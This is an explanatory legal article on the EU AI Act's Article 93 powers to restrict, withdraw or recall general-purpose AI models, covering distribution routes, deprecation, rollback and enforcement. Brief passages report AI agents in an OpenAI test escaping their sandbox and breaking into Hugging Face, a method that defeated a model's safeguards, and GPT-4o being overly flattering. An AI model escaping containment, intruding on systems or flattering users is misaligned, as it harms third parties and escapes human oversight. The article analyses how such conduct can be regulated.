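# Legal powers to compel the withdrawal or recall of general-purpose AI models

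## General-purpose AI models and the ways they leave service

A legal power to compel the withdrawal of an AI model allows a public authority to order the company behind the model to stop supplying it or to disable copies that customers already have. For most of the short history of general-purpose models, the companies that make them have decided when to take them out of service, but governments now claim a part in that decision. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to cut off foreign nationals from two of its newest models. Anthropic took both offline for everyone and announced this the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Since August 2026 the European Commission, the executive of the European Union, has been able to enforce the part of the EU's AI Act that covers general-purpose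 models, including a power under Article 93 to restrict, withdraw or recall them.

A general-purpose AI model can do many different jobs, whereas older AI programs mostly do one, such as flagging suspicious card payments or reading number plates. The same model can draft a letter, translate it and write the software that sends it, and other companies can build it into their products. The definition in the EU AI Act's *Article 3* requires both features. The model must "competently" perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and it must be possible to integrate it into a variety of other systems. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the Act gives a measurable rule of thumb. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate text, speech, or images or video from a written prompt. Developers typically use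 about that much computation to train a model with one billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. The Commission allows exceptions in both directions.

The Act calls the most capable of these models "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". It defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models that has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale to everyone who builds on the model. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times the figure above. The provider must then test the model for dangerous behaviour, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A "provider" is the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. This includes a California company that supplies a model in the EU.

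Withdrawing one model can affect many products. A law firm's research tool and a shop's chat assistant may both depend on the same model, and their users may never have heard of it. The Act calls the companies that make such products downstream providers. If the model becomes unavailable, their products stop working unless the companies can switch to another model.

### How a model reaches its users

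Whether anyone can stop a model depends on who holds a working copy of it. A model is stored as a set of files, and the most important ones contain its weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone with the weights and powerful enough hardware can run the model, while everyone else has to send requests to someone who is running it.

The European Commission's (2025) guidelines for providers give nine examples of placing a model on the EU market, from a chatbot on a website to a physical copy. Nearly all of them fall into three categories, depending on who has the weights: models offered through the provider's own service, models offered through a cloud company, and models that users download. Versions that a customer has trained further are a fourth category.

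On the provider's own service, people use the model through an app or website, or their software reaches it through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. Users exchange text with the model but never receive its weights. The provider holds the only working copies, on computers it owns or rents, so stopping the model is about as simple as stopping any website.

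Withdrawing a model is more complicated when a cloud company resells it. Many businesses buy models from the firm that already runs their computing, and the copy they use sits in that firm's data centres. Who operates the service varies, even for a single provider. The retirement dates in Anthropic's public schedule, *Model deprecations*, apply to its own API, its platform on Amazon's cloud and Microsoft Foundry, all of which Anthropic operates. Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud set their own dates, so a Claude model can be retired on one service and still be available on another. When the US government lifted its order on 30 June 2026, Anthropic announced that Fable 5, one of the two models, would return to its own platforms the next day and to the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft "as quickly as possible". This suggests that the provider cannot do everything alone for these services,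 though switching a model off may not involve the same delay.

A customer can also have its own version of a model, made by fine-tuning. This means training a finished model a little further on the customer's own examples, so that it answers in the house style or knows the customer's products. If the customer fine-tunes through the provider's API, the tuned weights stay on the provider's computers and the customer can in practice only send requests to them. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned versions on the same date as the underlying model. If the customer instead downloads the weights and fine-tunes them, the tuned copy is on the customer's machines and the original developer may not know that it exists.

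An order to withdraw a model must be addressed to someone, so it matters legally who counts as the provider. The Commission's guidelines treat control over the weights as an important factor in deciding whether the original provider or the customer has modified a model. A customer who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the change is large. The Commission's indicative threshold is one third of the computation used to train the original. If the customer cannot find out or estimate that figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other. The Commission accepts that few modifications reach this level today. Most companies that fine-tune a downloaded model therefore hold a working copy without being its provider.

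Downloaded weights are the hardest case. The developer of an open-weight model uploads the files to a public repository, and each download is a complete working model. The developer remains the provider under the guidelines even if another company hosts the repository. It can take the files down, which ends downloads from that address, but it can't reach copies people have already made. It also has little legal control over those copies. For a licence to count as free and open-source under the Act, it must let anyone use, modify and pass on the model, and the provider must undertake not to use its intellectual property to restrict that use. The Commission does allow narrow safety terms that rule out uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. Such a term gives the developer grounds for a complaint against a user it can identify, but it doesn't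 disable the user's copy.

Closed models can also end up on other people's machines. One of the Commission's nine examples is a model that the provider copies onto a customer's infrastructure, which some customers might want for secrecy. In that case, the provider at least has a contract with a known customer and can demand that the customer delete the files.

### How a model leaves service

Models usually leave service through deprecation, in which the provider announces a retirement date and names a replacement, and customers move to it. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for its publicly released models, and it gave 60 to 62 days in each of the five notices it issued from December 2025 to September 2026. On 30 September 2026, for example, it told developers that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would retire on 30 November, 61 days later. After the retirement date, requests to the model fail.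 In 2025, Anthropic gave users of an older model, Claude Opus 3, more than six months' notice.

Even an orderly retirement ends only the usual access to a model, and the model itself still exists. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of retired models for the long term and hopes to make them publicly available again someday. OpenAI may sell some developers dedicated computing capacity on which a model keeps running after its official shutdown.

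These notice periods are company policy, and companies can depart from them. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models, at least three for specialised variants, and perhaps two weeks for previews. On 14 October 2026 it announced that it would withdraw GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, three months later. A user on its developer forum complained of a shutdown "without required notice", though OpenAI may class these models differently. The policy also allows shorter notice when "safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline", so OpenAI could withdraw a model overnight on a regulator's order without breaching its published terms.

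A rollback is quicker and usually less disruptive. When a provider finds a fault in a new version, it sends users' requests to the previous version, as OpenAI did in April 2025 after an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. This works because the older version is still on the provider's servers and the provider controls where requests go. A rollback does little to fix a fault that the older version shares, and it does not affect copies on other people's computers.

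When a provider is compelled to stop offering a model, an outside authority sets the timetable. The provider may have no replacement ready and may think the order mistaken. Anthropic says the June 2026 order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time and took effect immediately. Customers who would normally have had 60 days' notice had none, though Anthropic's other models stayed available.

### Ability, authority and decision

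Public argument about stopping AI models tends to conflate the technical ability to stop a model, the legal authority to order a stop, and the decision to use that authority. The phrase "kill switch" is a good example. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reported that US lawmakers were proposing that developers build one in, so that they could suspend or shut down a model if it posed a severe risk. California's SB 1047, which the state's governor vetoed in 2024, would have imposed a similar duty. Such a switch gives the developer the ability to stop a model, but compelling the developer to use it still requires legal authority.

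The legal power to order a model's withdrawal does not always match the practical ability to carry it out. Between August 2025 and August 2026, the AI Act already imposed duties on model providers, and providers could have switched off any model they hosted themselves, but the Commission could not yet order corrective measures under those rules or fine anyone. With open-weight models, an authority may have the power to order a recall and the developer may be willing to comply, but copies that others have downloaded will keep running.

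On 11 September 2026 a reporter asked a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, about incidents in which OpenAI's AI agents had got out of control. He said that "in extreme cases and where necessary" the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* ("EU threatens AI providers with model recall"), an article on the German news site KIberblick, pointed out that the Commission had not before raised recall publicly in connection with actual incidents (Cornelißen, 2026). The statement had some value as a signal but did not change the law, because Regnier was describing, rather than using, a power that had been in force for almost six weeks.

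By then the Commission had only requested information. Its AI Office, which supervises these models, sent its first formal requests in late August. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, described further requests in November, which asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. The newsletter also covered an open letter in which civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to follow up with the whole range of measures, up to removal from the market. The signatories assume that the authority to take these measures exists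 and object that it has not been used.

In June 2026, a US order led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in a single evening. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. According to Anthropic, the letter covered foreign nationals. The CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that it did not order a general shutdown. But Anthropic had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", so it could only turn the models off for everyone or leave them on for everyone. It chose to turn them off, and Americans lost access too.

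### The main legal steps

- September 2024: California's governor vetoes SB 1047.
- 2 August 2025: the AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models begin to apply.
- 12 June 2026: the US Commerce Department orders Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5.
- 30 June 2026: the department lifts that order.
- 2 August 2026: the Commission's powers to enforce the AI Act against model providers take effect.
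- Late August 2026: the AI Office sends providers its first formal requests for information.
- 2 August 2027: the deadline arrives for models that were on the EU market before August 2025 to comply.

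## What restriction, withdrawal and recall mean for an AI model

Article 93 of the AI Act allows the European Commission to ask a provider to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". This was the wording on the Commission's *Article 93* page on 27 July 2026, six days before the power took effect.

A restriction limits who can get a model, or where, but otherwise leaves it on sale. A withdrawal ends further supply, and a recall targets copies that customers already have. Lawmakers took the terms "withdrawal" and "recall" from the law on physical goods, where they are easy to tell apart. A withdrawal stops the sale of kettles still in shops, while only a recall can reach those already in people's kitchens. The distinction is harder to apply to a model that customers query on the provider's server, because it is neither in a shop nor in their possession.

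### The definitions and their origin

The EU AI Act does not define restriction. Article 3 does define making a model available on the market, as supplying it for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. A restriction on making a model available is therefore some limit on that supply.

Anthropic's June 2026 release shows two forms such a limit could take, although the company chose them itself. As the law professor Perez describes in *The Law of Stop* (2026), Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure operators. It released the same model to the public as Claude Fable 5, with filters that passed requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to a weaker model. Limiting who can get the model clearly restricts its supply. The filters are harder to classify, because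 everyone can still get the model and only its answers change. A lawyer might call them a mitigation measure, which Article 93 lists separately and allows only after an evaluation of the model has raised serious concern.

Article 3 defines withdrawal and recall, but not restriction. Withdrawal is "any measure aiming to prevent an AI system in the supply chain" from "being made available on the market". Recall is "any measure aiming to achieve the return to the provider" of a system that deployers already have, or "taking out of service or disabling the use" of it. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system for more than private purposes.

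Smuha, in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, calls the Act "a product safety legislation at heart", and its definitions of withdrawal and recall support that description. They closely follow those in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), which governs how national authorities police goods on sale. In that regulation, withdrawal means keeping a product in the supply chain off the market, and recall means getting back a product that an end user already has. *Chapter I General Provisions* of the British version of an earlier EU regulation, 765/2008, contains the same two definitions.

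The AI Act usefully broadens recall for AI systems to include taking the system out of service and disabling its use. In the 2019 regulation, a recall aims only at the return of the product, which makes little sense for software because a user can send back a file and still keep a copy.

### "System" in one article, "model" in the other

Both definitions cover only an "AI system", whereas Article 93 concerns "the model". The Act distinguishes between the two. A model is typically one part of a system, which also needs an interface and other components before anyone can use it. Elsewhere in Article 3, the drafters named both, for example in the definitions of "provider" and "making available on the market". Their omission of models from the definitions of recall and withdrawal looks more like an oversight than a choice, though the text does not make this certain.

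A provider would have only a weak argument that the Commission therefore has no power to withdraw or recall a model, because Article 93 explicitly names models and two of its measures would otherwise have no effect. The gap matters more for what a recall includes. A provider might accept that it must get copies back, as in ordinary product law, but object that the added words about disabling apply only to systems.

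The Commission would presumably reply that the definitions for systems apply to models by analogy. It has already done this for "serious incident", another term that Article 3 defines only for systems. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply that definition's list of harmful events to models. But the guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

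The analogy is also awkward because a recall of a system concerns copies that deployers have, but the companies that receive a model are often downstream providers rather than deployers. Read word for word, the definition would not cover a software company that has the weights on its servers but has not yet used them. The Commission also uses the term loosely. Its guidelines describe the power as "recalling the model from the market", although in product law a manufacturer withdraws goods from the market and recalls them from the people who bought them.

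The two bodies of law also differ in which companies an authority can act against. Under the 2019 regulation, an authority can require corrective action from any "economic operator", including the manufacturer, the importer, the distributor and the warehouse that packs and ships the goods. Under Article 93, the Commission can send requests only to providers, so it can't send one to a company that merely passes on someone else's model. Such a company isn't a distributor under the AI Act either, because the Act defines distributors as companies that supply AI systems.

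### Models that stay on a server

If customers can reach a model only through the provider's API, the request would require the provider to stop answering calls from the EU. Whether that is a withdrawal or a recall depends on when the supply takes place. If the provider supplies the model again with every answer, a withdrawal is enough, because customers hold nothing to recall. If it supplied the model once, when the customer opened an account, a withdrawal would only keep out new customers, and cutting off existing ones would be a recall. The Act's phrase "for distribution or use" fits either reading. Continuous supply seems the more natural reading for a service that customers pay for as they use it, but a careful official would name both measures in the request.

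Either measure covers only the EU market, so the provider could keep serving customers elsewhere. It would then have to sort its customers by location. That is easier than sorting them by nationality, which Anthropic was unable to do in June, but it is still not trivial, because a company in Singapore can call the API from there and pass the answers on to users in France.

When a cloud company resells the same model, the request still goes to the developer, because selling Claude under the Claude name does not make the cloud company its provider. If the developer runs the service on rented machines, it can switch the model off itself. If the cloud company runs the service, the developer has to instruct it to stop, and the right to do so comes from their contract. Ending the sales would be a withdrawal, since the cloud company is part of the supply chain. Deleting the copy on the cloud company's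 servers looks more like a recall.

If the cloud company refused or delayed, the Commission could not compel it directly under Article 93. Perez warns that stopping an activity at one point can leave it running elsewhere. He proposes emergency authority to order an interruption at the infrastructure layer, which would include the companies that own the computers. The cloud company would then have a duty of its own, as distributors of ordinary goods already do.

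### A customer's modified version

Fine-tuning can make a customer the provider of the modified model, and so the recipient of any request to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The AI Act has no rule on when this happens, so the European Commission set one in its guidelines. A customer becomes the provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. The threshold is relative because the same adjustment takes more computation on a large model than on a small one.

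Suppose a developer trained a model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations. A customer who knows this figure becomes a provider by using more than 2 × 10²⁵ operations to modify the model. A customer who can neither find out nor estimate the figure has to use a fallback threshold of a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. If two such customers each used 10²⁵ operations to modify the model, only the one that didn't know the training figure would become a provider.

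The new provider's duties cover only its modification, for example documenting the data it added. If the original model had systemic risk, however, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the new provider must notify the Commission and take on the safety duties. The Commission's reason is that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large change will affect the risk. The law firm Slaughter and May points out in *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* that both companies may then have to comply with the rules. A request to the original provider would not bind the new provider, so the Commission would need to send two requests to stop both versions.

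Below the threshold, much depends on where the weights are. If the customer fine-tuned the model through the provider's API, the provider controls the weights, so the tuned version would probably count as the provider's own model and the provider would have to switch it off with the rest. If the customer downloaded the weights and tuned them on its own systems, nobody to whom the Commission could send a request under Article 93 would be able to stop the copy.

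Computation is also a poor guide to danger, because very little of it can be enough to train a model to stop refusing harmful requests. Under the guidelines, the threshold is only "indicative" and the European Commission assesses each case, so a small modification with a large effect on systemic risk could in principle make the customer a provider. But a company that wanted to avoid a provider's duties could cite the Commission's FAQ, which says that customers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances" and specifies these as modifications above one third.

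### Weights that people have downloaded

For an open-weight model, the request would go to the developer, which could comply with a withdrawal by taking the files down. But other people may have uploaded copies elsewhere, and someone who re-uploads an unchanged model isn't its provider because they didn't develop it.

A recall is also legally possible, because the definition depends on a measure's aim, not its success. A developer could carry out a recall by publishing a warning, urging users to delete their copies and asking other sites to remove theirs, even if most copies kept running. It is less clear whether the Commission could properly request this. Article 93 allows measures only "where necessary and appropriate", and a measure that disables nothing is hard to defend as appropriate. One argument for such a request is that a business running the model for paying customers has a reputation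 to protect and might well act on an official warning, though an anonymous user probably would not.

Recall comes closest to its original sense when the provider has copied a closed model onto a customer's own machines, because the provider knows whom to ask for the files. But it cannot easily check whether the customer kept a copy.

### Products and successors

A legal research tool built on someone else's model is an AI system, so the Article 3 definitions of withdrawal and recall apply to it directly. But a request under Article 93 would go to the model's provider, not to the tool's maker. If the provider withdrew the model, a tool that depends on the provider's API would lose access to it, while a tool whose maker has the weights would keep running. To take the tool off the market, a national market surveillance authority would normally have to act against its maker under the rules for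 AI systems. Where one company makes both the model and the product, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, the AI Office supervises both.

A model withdrawn in the EU may remain on sale elsewhere, and a foreign company may build it into a product that reaches European customers. Under the European Commission's guidelines, if a developer has excluded the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", a company that nevertheless brings a product containing the model to the EU becomes the model's provider. The guidelines do not cover a model that was on sale in the EU and then withdrawn, but by the same logic the next request would go to that company.

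Renaming a model should not exempt it from a withdrawal. The Commission counts everything a provider develops from the same large pre-training run, the initial training that builds general abilities, as one model. Orrick, in *EU Commission* (2025), notes that this includes versions fine-tuned for special purposes and that the one-third threshold applies only to downstream companies, so the original provider cannot avoid a withdrawal by training the model further. On this view, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are one model with two names, and the Commission could cover both with a single request.

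A successor with its own pre-training run is a new model and would need a new request. Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, is a less clear case. The Commission understands "model" broadly because techniques such as distillation make it difficult to say where one model ends. This suggests that it would treat a provider's distilled version as the same model as the original, though the provider could answer that the smaller model had its own pre-training run.

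Under the broad definition, every version is the same model, so a request to withdraw "the model" also covers the repaired version and the older version to which the provider might have rolled back. Anthropic brought Fable 5 back after training a filter against the method that had defeated its safeguards, and by the Commission's definition it was the same model throughout. A request would therefore have to specify which versions it covers and what the provider must do before it can resume supply. Perez finds that current provisions on stopping AI almost entirely omit how a system returns to service.

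The definition also benefits providers. The Commission applies the August 2027 deadline for older models to their whole lifecycle, so a new version built on an old pre-training run would seem to share the later deadline, whatever its name.

### A model used only inside the company

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. AI agents in the test (programs in which a model carries out tasks by itself) escaped their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Perez, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. No AI law played a part in stopping the intrusion.

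The Commission could not have used Article 93 at the time, because the power took effect only in August. If the same thing happened now, the Commission would have to ask whether a power over models on the market also applies to a model being tested internally.

The text of the AI Act suggests that these powers do not cover a model the company has not released. The Act defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market, and Article 3 excludes from the definition of a general-purpose model those "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) nonetheless treats the Act's application to internal use as an open question. It examines two exceptions that a company could rely on: Article 2(6), for systems and models made solely for scientific research and development, and Article 2(8),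 for research, testing and development before release. There are also arguments for covering internal use. The Act applies to providers that put an AI system into service, which includes supplying it for their own use in the EU, and it can apply where people in the EU use a system's output. Both arguments concern systems, so they give weaker support to a power over models.

The best argument for including internal models comes from the Commission's guidelines, under which a model counts as placed on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. An unreleased model that handles complaints from a chatbot's users might well qualify. A security test fits much less well, because nobody outside the company depends on it for a service and Article 2(8) expressly mentions testing. A break-in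 during a test may affect people's rights, but it is an accident, not a process for which the company uses the model.

The answer changes if the agents run on a model that is already on sale in the EU. The company is then a provider, and in the Commission's view the model in the laboratory is the same model that customers use. The Commission could request a withdrawal, but this would take the model away from customers who had no part in the incident and would not stop the test. A recall would be hardly better, because it concerns systems that someone has made available to deployers. One could argue that the company is its own deployer, since it uses the model under its own authority, but it doesn't supply itself on a market.

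A mitigation measure would suit such an incident better, because the Commission could ask for stricter isolation of the agents during tests. The Commission should also hear about the incident, because the AI Office's guidelines include serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model, including cyberattacks, in the reporting duty for models with systemic risk. The guidelines are less strict about a model that the company has never released. The AI Office "encourages close informal cooperation" while a provider is still training a model but does not require it.

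## The European Commission's power under Article 93 of the AI Act

Article 93 is one of seven articles, 88 to 94, on how the European Commission supervises providers of general-purpose models. Under these articles, the Commission would normally collect information about a model, test the model if the information was not enough, and then ask the provider to change or withdraw it. The text does not clearly require the Commission to take every step, but a provider asked to withdraw its main product would have good reason to argue that it does.

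### From a suspicion to an evaluation

Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the Act's rules for providers of general-purpose models, and requires it to entrust the work to the AI Office. A national regulator therefore cannot order a model's withdrawal, but it can ask the Commission to act where this is "necessary and proportionate" to its own tasks (Springlex, *Article 88 Enforcement of the obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models*). The AI Office can also open a case on its own initiative.

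Downstream providers have a right to complain under Article 89. A complaint does not determine the outcome by itself, but Mondaq expects that a well-supported one could supply the facts for an inquiry. Downstream providers often learn of a model's faults early, because their own customers run into them. But they depend on the model, so they have little reason to file a complaint that might lead to its withdrawal. The AI Office now runs a whistleblower tool for the model provider's own staff. It launched the tool alongside a channel for downstream providers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

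The Act also set up a scientific panel, now with 60 independent experts, which can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, a simple majority of the panel must approve the alert, which has to name a contact at the provider and give facts and reasons. The Commission may then request information, evaluate the model, request measures, or classify the model as one with systemic risk, which brings stricter duties. The alert does not oblige the Commission to do any of this.

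The Commission will probably begin any case with Article 91, which lets it request the documents that providers must keep and any other information it needs to assess their compliance. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, a request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A provider's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the provider remains responsible for what they write.

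If the answers are not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92, after consulting the board of member-state representatives. It can do this to check whether the provider complies, but only where the information gathered under Article 91 is "insufficient", or to investigate systemic risks, but only in models classified as having them. The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the Commission appoint outside experts to do the testing and request access through the API "or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The article does not explicitly mention the weights, but "further appropriate technical means" is broad enough to cover them.

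Article 92 contains no rule allowing the Commission to evaluate models before release, although Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that it can. A provider could resist a request for pre-release access because the Act's rules on models do not clearly apply to unreleased ones.

### Measures, commitments and fines

Under Article 93 the Commission may request three kinds of measure where "necessary and appropriate". Point (a) covers steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which contain the duties of all providers, such as keeping technical documentation, respecting copyright and, for companies outside the EU, appointing a representative. Point (b) covers measures to reduce a systemic risk, but only if an evaluation under Article 92 has produced a "serious and substantiated concern". Point (c) covers restriction, withdrawal and recall, and adds no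 further condition.

Point (a) does not mention Article 55, which contains the extra duties for models with systemic risk. Read literally, it does not let the Commission ask a provider that has skipped its safety tests to run them. The Commission would have to evaluate the model first and then use point (b), or go straight to point (c) and ask for a restriction or withdrawal. The legislators are very unlikely to have intended a request for safety tests to be harder to make than a request to restrict or withdraw the model.

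Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and Cornelißen expects that it usually will. During the dialogue, the provider of a model with systemic risk can offer commitments to reduce the risk. The Commission can make these binding by decision and declare that it has no further grounds for action. For example, a provider whose agents had escaped from a test might promise to run such tests only on computers without an internet connection.

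Both sides could prefer binding commitments to a withdrawal. The provider would keep its model on sale, and the Commission would get an enforceable promise without having to prove an infringement. EU competition law lets the Commission reopen a case if a company breaks its commitments or the facts change, but Article 93 has no equivalent. Article 101 also does not list broken commitments as a separate ground for fines, so the Commission might first have to request the promised measure under Article 93 and then fine the provider for not taking it.

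Article 94 gives model providers the procedural rights that companies have under the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation. The authority must state its grounds, inform the company of its legal remedies and normally hear it before acting. To answer the case against it, a company also needs to see the evidence. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that draft rules of October 2026 would let only a company's outside advisers see the file. That would protect other companies' secrets, but the provider's engineers, who are best able to spot a flawed test, could not check the evidence themselves.

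The Commission enforces these requirements with fines under Article 101. According to the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026), the maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million, and a start-up with €50 million could be fined up to €15 million, or 30 percent of its annual turnover. The Commission can fine a provider if it finds that the provider intentionally or negligently broke the Act's rules, failed to answer a request for information or answered it wrongly, refused access to a model, or failed to carry out a measure requested under Article 93.

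According to Rijo's report, the draft would give the Commission five years to impose a fine. Any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a total of ten years, so a provider could not expect to escape a fine by drawing out a case.

### Does a request bind the provider?

A provider that wanted to keep its model on sale could argue that Article 93 only lets the Commission "request" a withdrawal, and that a request can be refused. Articles 91 and 92 each have a separate paragraph saying that the provider "shall" supply what the Commission has requested, but Article 93 has no such paragraph. The only thing Article 93 allows the Commission to make "binding" is a commitment, and that requires a formal decision. On this reading, the Commission would need some further legal act to order a withdrawal.

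The best argument that a request under Article 93 is binding is that Article 101 allows a fine for refusing it, which would be strange if compliance were voluntary. Recital 164, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, also describes requests to restrict, withdraw or recall a model as a way of enforcing the provider's obligations. Commentators mostly assume that the power is compulsory. WSGR Data Advisor describes it as "requiring" measures, and Cornelißen uses the German verb for ordering them. The Commission's own descriptions are more cautious. Its page on the AI Office refers to the ability to "request information and measures" and to apply sanctions.

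Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told a questioner before August that "requests for information and, where necessary, access to models will become mandatory", Agence Europe reported. She did not mention withdrawals, but this means little because the question was about staff and technical capacity.

For the AI systems it supervises, the AI Office can send either a formal request by decision or a "simple" request, which according to Mondaq a company need not answer. The office titled its first letters to model providers "Simple request for information", as Mätzler notes, although Article 91 obliges model providers to reply. A provider could therefore argue that the Commission itself distinguishes between binding and non-binding requests, and that Article 93 does not specify which kind of request it covers.

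On balance, the fine for non-compliance makes it much more likely that a request under Article 93 is legally binding. Providers may prefer this reading, because a company can ask the EU courts to annul an act that has legal effects but normally cannot challenge an invitation. A provider that called the request voluntary would therefore weaken its own ability to challenge it in court.

The Commission depends on the provider to carry out a binding request, because nothing in Articles 88 to 94 allows it to block a model itself. Article 101, as adopted in 2024, contains no daily penalty that would grow while the provider refused to comply. The Commission would instead have to account for the length of the refusal when setting a fine. A very rich company might decide that a few months of sales were worth the risk of being fined.

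### Does a withdrawal require an evaluation first?

Point (b) requires an evaluation. The drafters left this condition out of point (c) of the same sentence, which looks deliberate. The rules on evaluations support this reading. The AI Office may evaluate a model for compliance only if the information it already has is insufficient. If a provider's own documents proved a serious breach, the office would have no ground for a compliance evaluation, so requiring one before any withdrawal would protect the providers with the clearest breaches.

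A provider would answer that this makes the strongest measure the easiest to use. The Commission would need tests and a well-founded concern before asking for a better filter, but could ask for the model to be withdrawn without either. EU law requires authorities to choose the least burdensome measure that works, and it is hard to know which one works without examining the model. A Mondaq article presents the powers as a sequence that starts with information, moves to an evaluation and corrective measures, and reaches a restriction on availability only "in serious cases".

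The provider's argument is a sensible account of what the Commission should usually do, but a less convincing reading of the text. If every withdrawal needed the evaluation and the systemic-risk concern in point (b), the Commission could never withdraw a model whose provider refused to obey the basic rules. The words "necessary and appropriate" already protect providers from a hasty withdrawal, because the Commission would have to defend its choice in court. Without test results of its own, it would need other strong evidence, such as the provider's incident reports.

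### Can the Commission withdraw a model without systemic risk?

Point (c) refers to "the model". Where the drafters wanted to limit a rule to the most capable models, they did so expressly, including in Article 93, which allows only "the provider of the general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" to offer binding commitments. Point (a) covers ordinary models, since Articles 53 and 54 apply to every provider. The natural conclusion is that point (c) covers ordinary models too.

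The argument against letting the Commission withdraw models without systemic risk is based on the purpose of the power. If the developer of a modest translation model failed to publish the required summary of its training data, withdrawing the model over a missing document would seem disproportionate. The developer could add that a dangerous model would normally be one with systemic risk, so the Commission does not need to withdraw other models. The Commission could reply that companies are more likely to ignore a rule with no final sanction. It could also say that it would first request the summary under point (a) and then impose a fine, so a provider would face withdrawal only if it refused both to publish the summary and to pay the fine.

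This is the question most likely to affect small companies. Virkkunen told reporters that the Commission had sent questions about copyright and training data to about 20 firms, twice as many as it had asked about safety, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. If point (c) covers ordinary models, their providers are worse off than the largest laboratories in one respect, because they cannot end a case by offering commitments. They can still talk to the AI Office, but Article 93 gives the Commission no express power to make the outcome binding and close the case.

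### What about models released before August 2025?

Providers of these models have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025). Until then, the Commission cannot sensibly use point (a) against such a model, because the provider has not yet missed a deadline. Requesting information under Article 91 is also difficult, since the purpose of such a request is to assess compliance.

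Withdrawal is less clear. The provider would argue that recital 164 describes withdrawal as a way of enforcing obligations and that the provider's own obligations have not yet fallen due, so asking it to reduce a systemic risk now would bring forward a duty that lawmakers had postponed. The Commission could answer that the extra time applies to the provider's duties and not to its own powers. The second ground for an evaluation is to investigate systemic risks, whether or not anyone has broken a rule, and the condition in point (b) also concerns risk. On this reading, a request under Article 93 would create a new duty, with a separate fine for ignoring it.

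The Commission has the stronger argument where an evaluation has found a serious danger, because it would be odd if the EU's only supervisor of these models had to leave a dangerous one on the market until a deadline set for paperwork. Where the complaint is only about documents, the provider should win. Many older models, such as GPT-4o, will no longer be offered by the time anyone has to decide the question. It will matter for longer with newer versions built on an old pre-training run, which seem to share the later deadline.

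### National authorities and the Digital Omnibus

National market surveillance authorities have clearer powers over AI systems than the Commission has over models. Under Article 79, an authority with sufficient reason to think a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must evaluate it. If the authority finds that the system breaks the Act's rules, it must require the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system within a set period of at most 15 working days. If the company does not do enough, the authority must take provisional measures to restrict the system, ban it from the national market, withdraw it or recall it.

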